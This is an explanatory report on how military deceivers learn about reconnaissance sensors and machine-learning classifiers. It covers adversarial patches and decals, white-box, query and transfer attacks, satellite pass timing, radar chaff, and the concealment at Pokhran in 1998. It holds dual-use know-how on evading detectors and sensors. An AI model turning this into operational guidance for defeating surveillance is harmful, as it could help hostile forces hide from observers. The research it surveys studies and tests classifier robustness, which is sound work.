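# What a deceiver must know about enemy reconnaissance and about military classifiers

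## What a deceiver has to find out about an observer

Military deception means deliberately misleading an enemy about what forces exist, where they are and what they are about to do. Visual deception uses camouflage to hide real objects and decoys to show false ones. For most of the twentieth century, deceivers had to mislead pilots, lookouts and photographic interpreters (specialists who study aerial and satellite pictures). Armies now hand part of these observers' work to classifiers, computer programs that learn from examples to assign an image or a signal to a category such as "truck" or "aircraft". In this report, the deceiver is the side that hides or fakes, and the observer is the side whose sensors, interpreters or classifiers the deceiver wants to mislead.

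A military classifier seems hard to mislead because its owner keeps it secret, outsiders cannot test pictures on it, and a retrained version may replace it at any time. What could an enemy know that would help?

A deceiver may need to find out very little about an observer, and may act on a guess. In June 2026, while Ukraine was sending AI-assisted drones against Russian supply trucks, some of the trucks appeared in vivid zebra stripes. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, that developers train such systems on pictures of obvious targets. Forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol of the invasion would be natural cues. Whoever painted the trucks could act on a fair guess about the training pictures, without a copy of the Ukrainian software, as long as they were willing to be wrong.

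### Five questions

The U.S. Army (2019), in its field manual FM 3-13.4, describes deception as feeding a "conduit", the path by which information reaches an enemy commander. A sensor registers something, people and machines pass it on, and someone at the end decides. Planners have to understand each sensor and link on that path, and also each "filter", meaning any point that combines or colours the information. A classifier fits the description of a filter rather well. The manual contains no list of five questions, but its planning steps come down to these:

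1. When and where does the observer look? Army planners ask when a conduit is available, because "the enemy cannot register or respond to what it cannot see". A deceiver who knows when a satellite passes can keep the real equipment indoors for those minutes. A decoy on display at any other hour is wasted work.
2. What do the observer's sensors register? A wooden tank may pass in a photograph and still be stone cold in an infrared image.
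3. Which signs does the observer take as evidence? Photographic interpreters work from recognition keys, visible signs by which they identify an object or an activity. Army planners reason backwards here: first what the enemy should do, then what he must believe in order to do it, then what he must see in order to believe it. They also hunt for signs that contradict the story, since one of those can undo the rest.
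4. Did the deception work? Feedback is whatever evidence reaches the deceiver of what the observer saw or believed. Planners imagine the enemy's response in advance, work out which parts of it their own side could detect, and assign someone to watch for them.
5. How long does the knowledge stay valid? Observers move sensors, change procedures and learn old tricks; the Army warns that an enemy will not believe a story that closely copies a deception already exposed. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), gave any specific zebra paint job "a brief shelf life", because developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles.

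Under Army doctrine, a deception uses enemy reconnaissance only to reach the commander, and it fails if it changes his beliefs but not his actions. Researchers who attack classifiers usually count an attack as a success when the classifier gives the wrong label, whether or not anyone would have acted on that label.

### How a classifier learns, and how it errs

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides the life of a classifier into a training stage and a deployment stage in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For training, developers gather training data, a large number of pictures each labelled with the right answer. The program's output for any picture depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. At first the output is close to random. The training procedure measures the error with a formula called the loss function, adjusts every parameter slightly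 to reduce it, and repeats this many times. In De Cubber's description, the algorithm works out "for itself" how to connect colours, patterns and textures with labels, so no programmer writes a rule that tanks have turrets.

After a classifier is deployed, its parameters stay fixed until the next update. It gives each new picture a score for every category. Most reconnaissance tasks require a detector, which also marks where the object is in the picture.

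A deceiver can exploit this in two ways, which discussions of military AI often conflate. The simpler way is to make an object look unlike anything in the training data, or "out of distribution", as Humphreys said of the zebra stripes. The Defense Post (2024) reported a similar explanation for the car tyres that Russian crews had laid on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, said that tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. Other analysts had thought the tyres were there to break up the aircraft's infrared signature, or simply as protection, so the intention can only be inferred. Stripes and tyres require no calculation, but the deceiver cannot tell beforehand what the classifier will output.

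The other way is to calculate the change. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by calculation so that a model misjudges it. Write *x* for a picture, *c(x)* for its true label and *f(x)* for the label the classifier assigns. In the usual formulation the attacker looks for a small alteration δ such that

*f(x + δ)* ≠ *c(x)*, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the alteration and ε is a limit low enough that a person notices nothing odd. At TNO, the Dutch applied-research organisation, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), allowed no pixel to change by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. They calculated one such pattern from videos of military and civilian vehicles 1,500 metres away and laid it over videos taken at other distances. The median fall in the detector's accuracy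 score was more than 95 per cent.

An adversarial patch is a calculated pattern that the attacker confines to a limited area but makes no attempt to hide. The attacker prints or paints it so that it can go into a real scene.

Outside the laboratory, people who want to get past a classifier often don't calculate which changes would fool it. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which criminals had made by cropping, masking and blurring images rather than by optimisation. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion about attempts to hide objects from US military systems.

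### White-box, query and transfer attacks

What an attacker can calculate depends on access to the model, and there are three cases to keep apart.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has a full copy of the model, including its parameters. The attacker can then work out how each pixel affects the output and adjust the picture much as training adjusts the parameters. NIST notes that this is a strong assumption, and that researchers study such attacks mainly to see how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary.

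In a query attack, the attacker submits inputs to the real model instead of a copy and uses the answers to choose the next input. The answers may be detailed scores or only a label, but the attacker must be able to keep querying the model long enough to learn from it.

In a transfer attack, the attacker has neither a copy of the target model nor a way to query it. They compute a white-box attack on another model, the surrogate, and hope it also works on the target. How often it does depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

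Researchers use "black-box" inconsistently, sometimes for both query attacks and transfer attacks and sometimes for query attacks alone. *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, a help page for the HEART library, a software toolkit that tests models, defines a black-box attacker as one who has no information about the model but can submit inputs and observe outputs. That definition covers only query attacks. The TNO researchers define the term the same way. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found both kinds under the one name. Their introduction describes black-box attackers as people who can send queries, but their classification includes a column for attackers who cannot.

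Query attacks and transfer attacks share a name, but for a military system the difference between them matters more. A classifier on board a drone does not accept queries from outsiders, so the success of a query attack on a commercial image service has little bearing on it. The same drone may still be open to a transfer attack if the enemy can find a public model and public pictures close enough to those used for the drone. Suya and colleagues therefore also sort attackers by how detailed the model's output is and how far the attacker's own data overlaps with the training data. Without that overlap, the success of a transfer attack may drop sharply.

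There are also mixed cases. Some attackers query the real model to improve their surrogate. Others know a model's architecture but not its parameters, a case NIST calls "gray-box".

### Changing the picture or changing the object

The TNO pattern is a digital attack because it is laid over the video, altering the image data after the camera has recorded the scene. According to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), manipulating pixel values in this way requires hacking into the camera system. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must obtain the full model to calculate the pattern, then get into the camera or its output stream to deliver it, perhaps during maintenance or through a software update. They consider success generally unlikely because military systems have layers of security, but the consequences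 could be severe.

An intruder who can already rewrite the observer's video might still use subtle patterns, probably because a frozen or blank screen would alarm the human operator and an invisible pattern would not.

A physical attack changes the object or its surroundings, not the observer's equipment. It became a practical idea when researchers printed adversarial examples, photographed the prints and found that the photographs still had some of the effect. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), attackers no longer needed direct access to the model's input data. But the pattern has to survive everything between the printer and the classifier.

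In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) calculated patterns for decals on vehicle roofs seen from above. They accounted for the limited range of colours a printer can reproduce, the limited flat surface on a roof, and the loss of fine detail with altitude. In one of their settings, a pattern 256 cells wide covers two metres and each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so about seven cells blur together across the width of a pixel. They detected no effect when they tested printed decals, but the test could show only that the success rate was below 13.3 per cent. Simulation had given 12.1 per cent, so the null result does not contradict it.

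Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had full knowledge of the detector they were attacking, but their simulations did not predict which patch arrangement would work best outdoors. In simulation the best arrangement was a set of strips laid around a car, which cut the detector's confidence that any object was there by 85.51 per cent on average. Outdoors a patch on the roof did better, because it stayed visible more consistently. Flat patches also work only from certain viewpoints, which is why *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) treats patterns over the whole surface of an object as a separate kind of attack.

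A camouflage officer of the 1940s would have recognized all of this. He controlled his own guns and netting but nothing in the enemy's photographic laboratory. He had to finish before the aircraft arrived, and he could only estimate the height and angle of its camera. An attacker who uses physical methods works under the same limits, and all five questions apply. An attacker who uses digital methods is more like an agent inside enemy headquarters who doctors the photographs.

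Decals designed to fool detectors also resemble ordinary camouflage in that they cover part of the vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues compared their decals with control objects of the same size and found that much of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object stuck on the roof. A study without such controls may credit the calculated pattern with an effect that came from covering part of the vehicle.

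### Old sources of knowledge and their counterparts

Deceivers have answered the five questions from several kinds of source, and each has a rough equivalent where the observer uses a classifier.

| How deceivers learned about human observers | Counterpart for a classifier | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Flight routines and satellite orbits | The times at which the drone or satellite carrying the camera passes | Hardly at all for satellites; small drones keep no public timetable |
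| Knowledge of the observer's cameras and radars | Resolution, wavelength and the processing of images before classification | Software may shrink or filter the picture, so the sensor's data sheet is not enough |
| Recognition keys, from manuals or from interpreters | Training images and their labels | Manuals put keys into words; learned cues lie spread across the parameters, where nobody can simply read them |
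| Captured equipment | A full copy of the model, for a white-box attack | A captured radar shows what the observer can register; a copied model also lets the attacker calculate the deception itself |
| The observer's reactions: intercepted reports, agents, bombs on decoys | Answers from the real model, for a query attack | Wartime reactions came late and had several possible explanations; a query returns a direct answer to an input of the attacker's choice |
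| Trials on one's own interpreters or on similar equipment | A surrogate model, for a transfer attack | People share eyesight and much of their experience; two models may differ in ways that no outsider can see |
| Signs that the observer had changed its methods | News of retraining or a software update | Interpreters relearn gradually; an update can change every copy at once and leave no outward trace |

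The row on reactions needs the most caution. A deceiver who sees bombs fall on a dummy airfield learns that the enemy either believed in it or had bombs to spare, but cannot repeat the trial a few hundred times with small variations, as a query attack does. Wartime feedback and query attacks are both ways to find out whether a deception worked, but success with one is poor evidence that the other is feasible.

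## When the observer looks and what its sensors register

A plane that is indoors when a satellite passes does not appear in the picture, so neither an interpreter nor a classifier, however recently retrained, can find it there. This makes the observer's timetable unusually valuable to a deceiver. In the 1960s, the staff of a secret American airfield received that timetable at their morning meetings.

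### Sheds in Nevada, painted holes in Tobruk

The CIA created Area 51 in the Nevada desert in 1955 to develop and test secret aircraft. One was the A-12, a very fast successor to the U-2 spy plane. It first flew there on 26 April 1962, according to the CIA's *About the A-12 OXCART*. Crews often hoisted prototypes onto tall outdoor poles to measure how strongly they reflected radar, and Soviet reconnaissance satellites passed overhead at regular intervals.

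*Revealed* (Handwerk, 2011) describes security meetings where staff received a roster of the Soviet satellites in orbit, with the time of each pass and the type of sensor on board. T.D. Barnes, who specialised in electronic countermeasures at the base, compared the roster to a bus schedule. Just before a satellite came over the horizon, the crew ran the aircraft into a "hoot-and-scoot" shed, then pulled it out again afterwards. Jim Freedman, a former procurement manager, remembered this mostly as a hassle.

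The sheds worked against cameras, but a heat sensor could still detect where an aircraft had been, because an aircraft parked in the desert sun keeps the ground beneath it cool, and the cool outline stays for a while after the aircraft has gone. The crews therefore built fake planes out of cardboard and other cheap materials and left them in the sun to cast false shadows. Sometimes they put heaters where the engines would have been, to make it look as if a plane had just landed. Like the real aircraft, the fakes had to be out of sight before the satellite arrived, and they had to stand in the sun long enough beforehand to cool the ground.

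All this rests on what veterans remembered about fifty years later, and the infrared part is hard to square with the optics. The staff had heard that the Soviets possessed a drawing of the plane, and assumed that an infrared satellite had supplied it. But a telescope at height *h* can separate two points on the ground only if they are at least

*d* = 1.22 λ*h*/*D*

apart, where λ is the wavelength and *D* the width of the telescope's mirror or lens. Warm ground radiates most strongly near 10 micrometres, about twenty times the wavelength of visible light. To pick out details of 3 metres from a height of 200 km, a satellite would have needed a mirror some 80 cm wide, with a sensitive heat detector behind it. That would have been a tall order in the early 1960s, and the drawing may well have come from somewhere else. If so, the crews were casting shadows for a sensor that could not make them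 out. They wasted some cardboard. The sheds would have been worth the trouble either way.

Peter Proud, a film art director, had no roster when he served as camouflage officer in Tobruk, the Libyan port that German and Italian forces besieged in 1941. He had to protect, among other things, the distillation plant that supplied most of the town's drinking water. The Italians had built the plant, so he could not hide its location or purpose, and he made it look destroyed instead. Shortly after a raid missed the plant, his men painted a large black hole across the roof and one wall, knocked down a disused chimney, made a line of craters like those left by a stick of bombs, and scattered rubble and wrecked vehicles around the compound. They also burned oily rags to make smoke. The enemy did not attack the plant again.

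Proud based his timetable on the habits of air forces, which photograph a place after bombing it to see what they have hit. The IBCC Digital Archive's *Evidence in Camera Vol 3 No 9*, an RAF magazine from 1943, shows the British doing this, with pictures of flooded German towns and of repair work on a dam, two days after the attack. German crews over Tobruk may have been quicker or slower, but Proud's time still ran from the raid. The raid also provided an explanation for his fake damage, since a bomb hole that appeared on a day without bombs would have puzzled any interpreter.

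Weapons and Warfare, a military-history blog, has a very similar account of Tobruk's coal-fired power station. There, Proud's men let off smoke bombs and brought down the chimney during a daylight raid, then later hung up cloth painted with bomb holes. The two accounts probably describe the same episode, since both include the chimney and the painted holes. If the blog has the sequence right, Proud was also trying to deceive the bomber crews, whose arrival he could see.

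Habits can change. *In the Dark*, a thesis chapter on British civil camouflage, describes how designers who had learned to disguise factories from observers in daylight had to re-examine what they knew about the bomber's view once the Luftwaffe began shifting to night bombing.

### The arithmetic of a satellite pass

A satellite operator has much less freedom than an air force, because gravity fixes most of the timetable. For a circular orbit the time of one revolution is

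*T* = 2π √(*a*³/μ),

where *a* is the distance from the centre of the Earth and μ, about 398,600 km³/s², expresses the strength of the Earth's gravity. At a height of 500 km, *a* is about 6,880 km and *T* comes to some 5,680 seconds, just under 95 minutes. In that time the Earth turns about 24 degrees to the east underneath the orbit. Each pass therefore crosses the equator some 2,640 km west of the one before. At the latitude of Area 51, about 37 degrees north, the gap is roughly 2,100 km.

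Suppose the satellite's orbit runs nearly over the poles and its camera can tilt 45 degrees to either side. The camera then reaches a strip of ground a little over 1,000 km wide, about half the distance between neighbouring passes. On each orbit the satellite crosses the base's latitude once heading north and once heading south, and usually only one of those crossings is in daylight. A single satellite therefore gets a usable daylight look at the base about every second day. Even when the satellite flies straight overhead, its camera can reach the base for only two and a half minutes.

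A cautious crew would keep everything hidden whenever the satellite is above the horizon. Each pass lasts less than 12 minutes, and there are four or five a day, counting those at night, so hiding completely from one satellite takes less than an hour a day.

The deceiver can draw up this timetable without a spy. Ground radars and telescopes can measure a satellite's position on a few passes, and later passes can be calculated from those measurements. The Indian teams preparing the 1998 nuclear tests at Pokhran relied on such predictions. The observer can fire the satellite's engine to change when it arrives, but fuel is limited and trackers will soon find the new orbit. The timetable doesn't show whether the camera will be pointed at the site on a given pass, so a deceiver who wants to be safe has to assume that it will be on every pass.

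### What constellations and drones do to the timetable

If a hundred such satellites are in orbit and each has a usable daylight pass every second day, the site faces fifty passes a day, or about one every quarter of an hour over twelve hours of daylight. The passes are as predictable as before, but the gaps between them are too short for much work on an aircraft. Under the cautious policy, the shed door would never open, because a satellite at a height of 500 km is above the horizon across about 3.6 per cent of the Earth's surface, so three or four of the hundred are above the horizon at any given base at any moment.

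Commercial companies do operate imaging fleets of about this size. The largest consist of small satellites whose pixels each cover at least three metres of ground. A 31-metre aircraft like the A-12 would be about ten pixels long in their images, which is enough to show that something is parked there but probably not enough to identify it. Sharper commercial satellites are fewer, and operators have to point them. A deceiver can still find gaps between their passes, at least by day and for now. But an enemy can buy images from several companies, and some of them operate radar satellites, which also work in the dark.

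A drone that circles over an area for hours leaves the deceiver no timetable of passes to plan around. The deceiver may hear the drone, pick up its radio link or detect it on radar, but that gives minutes of warning at best, and a small drone may give none. A continuous watch also records the kind of activity that crews at Area 51 carried out between satellite passes. It can show an aircraft rolling into a shed, soldiers carrying a dummy tank into position, or the dummy standing in the same spot all day while everything around it moves.

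Against an observer like that, a disguise has to work all the time and from every side. This may be part of the appeal of painting a supply truck in zebra stripes. The truck can't go indoors whenever a drone might be nearby, but the paint at least stays on it during deliveries.

### Wavelengths

Someone who knows when to hide must also know from what, and the Area 51 roster listed sensor types for this reason. Every sensor responds to a limited range of wavelengths. British bomber crews took advantage of this on the night of 24 July 1943, when they dropped bundles of foil-coated paper strips, codenamed Window, on their way to Hamburg. The German radars that directed anti-aircraft guns worked at about 560 MHz. Wavelength is the speed of light divided by frequency:

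λ = *c*/*f* = 300,000,000 / 560,000,000 ≈ 0.54 metres.

A thin conducting strip about half a wavelength (λ) long, here 27 cm, resonates. The radar wave drives a current back and forth along the strip, and because the timing of each trip matches the wave's oscillation, the current builds up and the strip radiates a strong echo. Averaged over all the directions a falling strip may point, its echo equals that of a reflector of roughly 0.15 λ², or about 0.04 square metres. Once a thousand strips have spread out, they return as much as a 40-square-metre reflector, which is comparable to a large bomber. A few bundles therefore looked like a formation, and a steady stream of them filled the screen with echoes that hid the real aircraft.

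The same strips would have been almost useless against a radar on another frequency. German night fighters later carried a radar that worked near 90 MHz, a wavelength of 3.3 metres. A 27 cm strip is only a twelfth of that, far too short to resonate, and hardly shows up. So the British had to know the frequency before they cut the foil. They had brought home parts of a German radar from the raid on Bruneval in 1942, and they could also measure the frequency from a distance with a receiver, because a radar has to transmit to work. They did not need to know how a German operator told one blip from another.

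The same physics explains why a pattern calculated for a camera does not affect radar. Printed colours differ because pigments absorb some wavelengths of visible light, which range from 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres, and reflect others. An imaging radar may work at a wavelength of 2 cm, tens of thousands of times as long. A film of ordinary ink a hundredth of a millimetre thick is one two-thousandth of that wavelength and does not conduct electricity. Radar waves pass through the ink, whatever its colour, and reflect off the metal roof underneath, so the echo is practically the same with or without the pattern.

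To alter a radar image, a deceiver must change the energy that returns to the antenna. Reconnaissance radar is usually synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into a picture. Zhang and colleagues, in their RAND report on attacks against US military systems, explain that man-made objects tend to appear bright because they have smooth, reflective surfaces and many right angles. A deceiver can add reflectors, which the team tried in simulation, or transmit false pulses. Darkness does not hide a target from SAR, which supplies its own illumination, and vegetation hides it much less than it would from a camera.

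### Distance

A sensor that works in the right band may still be too far away to register the detail that matters. Wartime camouflage designers accounted for this in their tests, because brushwork too fine to see from a bomber's height served no purpose. In a requisitioned skating rink in Leamington, England, they put scale models on a turntable under a moving lamp that represented the sun. colinmoss.info's *Concealment and Deception* quotes the artist Colin Moss, who worked there, as saying that the designers climbed a platform that corresponded to the height of an approaching bomber pilot and turned the model to see how it looked at different times of day.

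For most of the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet, about 4,600 metres, to stay out of reach of shoulder-fired missiles and light guns. Serbian forces therefore knew roughly how far away the observer would be. A person with good eyesight can separate two points about a sixtieth of a degree apart, which is 1.3 metres at that distance. To the naked eye at that height, a decoy made of wood and plastic sheeting, with a pipe for a gun, could pass for a real tank. From 300 metres the same eye can separate points 9 cm apart, so the decoy would have had to be far more detailed.

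NATO pilots also had cameras with magnification. In clear air, tenfold magnification reduces the smallest visible detail from 1.3 metres to 13 cm. The decoy therefore still needed the right outline and shadow and a believable location, as well as some warmth to fool an infrared camera. But the altitude floor let builders leave out many small details. Serbian forces could observe the floor from the ground, and they helped keep it in place, because NATO had set it to avoid their missiles and guns. Whenever NATO let pilots go lower to check a target before bombing it, a crude decoy became riskier.

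### The RAND Jeep trial

The same limit applies to patterns that an attacker calculates with complete knowledge of a detector. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a Jeep Wrangler, attaching patches to it and laying others on the ground along its route. They drove it around a property with dense foliage and open high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet.

They trained three detectors, two on overhead pictures of towns and cities and one on drone footage of a Humvee in the desert. They calculated the patches from full copies of all three, which gave the hiding side complete knowledge of them. They kept the colours within what a printer can produce and designed one patch to tolerate changes in scale. When they inserted the patches digitally into pictures from the detectors' own data sets, detection rates fell to nearly zero for every detector.

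In the field the patches did much less. All three detectors located the unpatched Jeep in most frames. The patches could make a detector misplace the box it drew around the Jeep, or draw two boxes and treat the Jeep as two objects. This does little to hide a valuable vehicle, since an analyst can still look inside a box on the screen. Above about 100 feet even this effect disappeared, because the camera no longer recorded the patterns clearly.

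The two tests differed in more than distance. The digital test used the kind of pictures the detectors had trained on, while the field test used a Jeep in the desert. Two of the three detectors were not meant for desert scenes, and none had a category for Jeeps. One often labelled the Jeep a building, with or without a patch. The team shows example frames from the field test but gives no success rate, so the size of the drop is unknown. Still, with the same Jeep and the same detectors, the patches had some effect at low altitude and none higher up, which points to scale as a cause.

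The figure of 100 feet belongs to one camera and one set of patches. What carries over to other cases is the number of pixels that fall on the pattern: its width divided by the width of ground that one pixel covers. Take a patch 2 metres wide and a satellite with pixels of 30 cm, about the sharpest pictures on general sale. Then

2 / 0.3 ≈ 6.7,

so the patch is about seven pixels across and fills some 45 pixels in all. Each pixel records the average colour of everything inside it. If the pattern is 256 cells wide, like the roof decals that Shrestha and colleagues designed, almost 1,500 cells go into each average. For cells that vary at random, averaging *n* of them reduces the contrast by a factor of √*n*, here about 38. What the detector receives is a nearly uniform, muddy square. A car 4.5 metres long still covers about 15 pixels by 6, has an outline and casts a shadow, so a detector built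 for such pictures may find the car perfectly well.

An attacker who knows the pixel size can do somewhat better by painting a few large blocks instead of fine detail. In a seven-by-seven grid, the attacker chooses the colours of only 49 blocks, whereas the original pattern had more than 65,000 cells. The blocks also have to work wherever the pixel grid falls across them, which will differ on every pass. Forty-nine blocks may or may not be enough to mislead a good detector, but the attacker cannot begin to find out without knowing how sharp the picture will be.

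Zhang and colleagues compare their flights with a more realistic case, an aircraft at 25,000 feet watching from about 250 km away. At that distance, the line of sight meets the ground at less than two degrees, so a flat patch on a roof is seen almost edge-on. Two metres of pattern along the line of sight appear as six centimetres or less. The team concludes that patches would plausibly have to be at least as big as football fields, which rules out vehicles and leaves only fixed or nearly fixed objects. I would not treat that size as a specification, since a smaller patch could cover as many pixels if the camera had a longer lens.

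 A camera that can zoom cuts the other way too, because the attacker cannot know in advance how large the patch will appear.

Video makes hiding harder still. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a patch worked in 99 per cent of frames, a camera taking 30 frames a second would detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. This calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. But successive frames look almost alike, so a patch that works in one will often work in the next, and the real gaps between detections could be much longer.

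### Several sensors at once

At Area 51, one shed was enough against the cameras, but the crews thought they also needed cardboard and heaters against infrared sensors. The RAND team imagines an observer who combines a camera, synthetic aperture radar (SAR) and intercepted radio traffic. A printed patch has no effect on the radar or the radio receiver, and the team knew of no calculated attack that worked on more than one type of sensor.

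How much this helps the observer depends on how the system combines the results. Suppose that a deceiver has an 80 per cent chance of fooling each of three sensors, independently of the others. If a single detection is enough to send an analyst to look, the deceiver must fool all three, and the chance is 0.8³, about 51 per cent. If the system takes a majority vote, fooling any two will do:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90.

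A vote among sensors helps the observer only when each sensor is right more often than wrong. If the sensors are usually wrong, the vote would leave the observer worse off than a single sensor. If the system instead reacts to every detection, one cheap decoy in one band can set off an alarm.

Zhang and colleagues are wary of simple voting too. They cite a self-driving Uber test car with a camera, a radar and a laser scanner that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, each time discarding the record of her earlier movement. In the team's reading, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed as well. They recommend that a system keep a running record of each object and match new detections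 to it, whatever the current label. Even when nobody is trying to deceive the observer, as in this case, extra sensors protect it only if the software uses them well.

For radio traffic, the team found that crude changes to the signal could do more damage than a calculated attack. A program that recognises speakers by their voices identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 per cent of the time. A calculated disturbance lowered this to 70 per cent, adding static lowered it to 56, and reducing the sampling rate (the number of measurements of the sound per second) lowered it to 32. Cutting the sampling rate by just 10 per cent did significant damage, although listeners did not notice the change. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the calculated attack, because the team had designed it against a speech-to-text program and then tried it on the speaker-recognition program. When the team sent recordings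 over a real radio link, the noise alone defeated automatic transcription of both altered and unaltered clips.

### How a deceiver learns about sensors

Much of this knowledge is available to an outsider. Anyone with the right equipment can track a satellite or measure the frequency of a radar that is transmitting. Commercial satellite companies advertise the sharpness of their pictures. For a secret satellite, the optical formula used above for Area 51 sets a limit on sharpness. In visible light, from 500 km, a mirror one metre wide cannot separate points much less than 34 cm apart, and for a 2.4-metre mirror the limit is about 14 cm. A deceiver who can estimate the size of the telescope can therefore work out the finest detail it could resolve, which software cannot improve by much.

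Other things are harder to learn because an outsider cannot measure them with a telescope or a radio receiver. A drone's height and camera angle may change from one minute to the next, and the software may shrink or enlarge a frame before the classifier receives it. Zhang and colleagues advise observers to run each picture through detectors at several scales, since a patch that works at one size is very unlikely to work at all of them.

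A stolen copy of the classifier fills only some of these gaps. Its files may show what image size it takes, but they do not contain the observer's next flight plan. The RAND team had every parameter of three detectors, yet the effect still disappeared at about 100 feet. The crews at Area 51 needed only the time of the next pass to keep an aircraft out of the picture.

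## What the observer takes as evidence: recognition keys and training images

In the 1990s, American satellites regularly photographed India's nuclear test site at Pokhran, in the Thar Desert. Indian engineers could stop work whenever a satellite passed over, but a test shaft was too big to hide in a shed, and whatever they had already dug up, parked or laid out stayed in view. To keep a test secret, they also had to know which of those traces an interpreter would take as evidence.

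### How interpreters read a test site

An interpreter identifies an object by its shape, size, shadow and surroundings, usually by comparing it with older pictures of objects already identified. An activity is harder to identify because it shows only in combinations of objects and in changes between pictures.

Before an underground nuclear test, engineers lower the device into a shaft and run diagnostic cables from it to instruments that record the explosion. Then they fill, or "stem", the shaft with earth to keep the blast from breaking out into the air. The recognition keys for Pokhran were the signs of this work that a camera can record from above: the cables, the earth piled beside the shaft for stemming, and the trucks and people.

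Declassified American messages about the site, edited by Burr (2013) for the National Security Archive, show how uncertain such signs can be. On 13 December 1995, officials noted that one thick cable had become two thinner ones joined together. Two days later the cables looked different again, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle. The view was "clear as mud". At another spot there were many trucks and people, and what was probably a satellite television truck. Someone joked that the crew wanted MTV, but the dish may have carried encrypted messages.

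The worth of a key depends on how much more often it appears before a test than at other times:

*L* = *P*(sign | test) / *P*(sign | no test).

Once interpreters have seen the sign, they should multiply the odds of a test by *L*. Suppose the odds in a given week are 1 to 50, and trucks are busy before 90 per cent of tests but in only 5 per cent of ordinary weeks. Then *L* is 90/5, or 18, so the odds rise to 18 to 50 and the chance of a test is about 26 per cent. If trucks are busy in 45 per cent of ordinary weeks, *L* is only 2 and the chance stays below 4 per cent. A deceiver can therefore weaken a key by hiding the sign before a test, or by showing it repeatedly when no test follows.

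### The ambassador's photograph

Around 10 December 1995, the State Department decided to protest. Within days the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, met A.N. Varma, principal secretary to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao. Wisner showed him a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would "backfire". India did not test, and Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, credits American pressure. Burr thinks Rao had let the scientists prepare but was never going to approve a test.

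Accounts differ on how much India learned from the photograph and the American protest. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, writes that the protest gave India an "excellent understanding" of the interpreters' keys. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for the US Congress, says only that it may have given India some insight. Best's account seems closer to the truth. Indian engineers already knew that an overhead camera can record trucks. They could have learned from the photograph how fine the detail was, unless the Americans had blurred it first, and from Wisner's argument they would have learned which objects looked incriminating. They could also read about the American suspicions in *The New York Times*, which reported them on 15 December.

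The Americans may have drawn their own lesson, that activity at Pokhran did not lead to a test, and it helped India more. In May 1996 Atal Bihari Vajpayee, whose first government lasted 13 days, ordered tests. According to *India is now a nuclear weapons state*, Nuclear Weapon Archive's history of the 1998 tests, the devices were already in the shafts when he called the tests off. Activity at Pokhran kept ending without an explosion, which pushed *L* towards 1. Nothing suggests that India planned this, but Richelson thinks the retreat of 1995 may have helped convince American analysts that there would be no test in 1998. On 13 April 1998, about three weeks after preparations had begun, a CIA paper suggested that no change in India's nuclear weapons policy was imminent.

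### Pokhran, May 1998

Vajpayee had returned to power in March, and this time the army engineers dealt with the keys one by one. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, they did much of the work at night. At dawn they drove the heavy equipment back to its original spot, so that an interpreter comparing two pictures would conclude it had never moved. They shaped heaps of sand to match the dunes, which the wind lines up in one direction. They covered the cables they laid and put the native plants back on top.

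Clark adds that the scientists travelled in small groups under false names and wore army fatigues at the site, so that in a picture they would pass for the soldiers who maintained the range. The shafts had code names such as "White House" and "Taj Mahal" in case anyone was listening in.

Most of these measures kept the site looking as it had the day before. The interpreters looked for change, and the engineers could check for it themselves because they knew exactly how their site had looked. The engineers did not need to know how the Americans weighed one sign against another.

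The camouflage netting visible in a photograph of a shaft mouth may have been a mistake. Nuclear Weapon Archive points out that if this was one of the shafts from the early 1980s, it had presumably stood uncovered for almost two decades. Adding the netting would then have changed the site's appearance.

Clark also describes a diversion at Chandipur, a missile range on the east coast, more than a thousand miles away. India was preparing to test the Trishul, an anti-aircraft missile of little interest to American intelligence. By his account, the Indians displayed recognition keys there instead of hiding them, moving in extra equipment so that the preparations looked like those for an Agni, a ballistic missile of great interest to the Americans.

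On 11 May India exploded three devices at once, and on 13 May two more.

### What is documented and what may be legend

It is well established that India hid its preparations. The Independent quoted a CIA spokesman as saying the Indians had gone "to some lengths" to conceal their activities. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official inquiry, agreed that the concealment had been effective and that the Indians had avoided signs they had learned about in 1995 and 1996.

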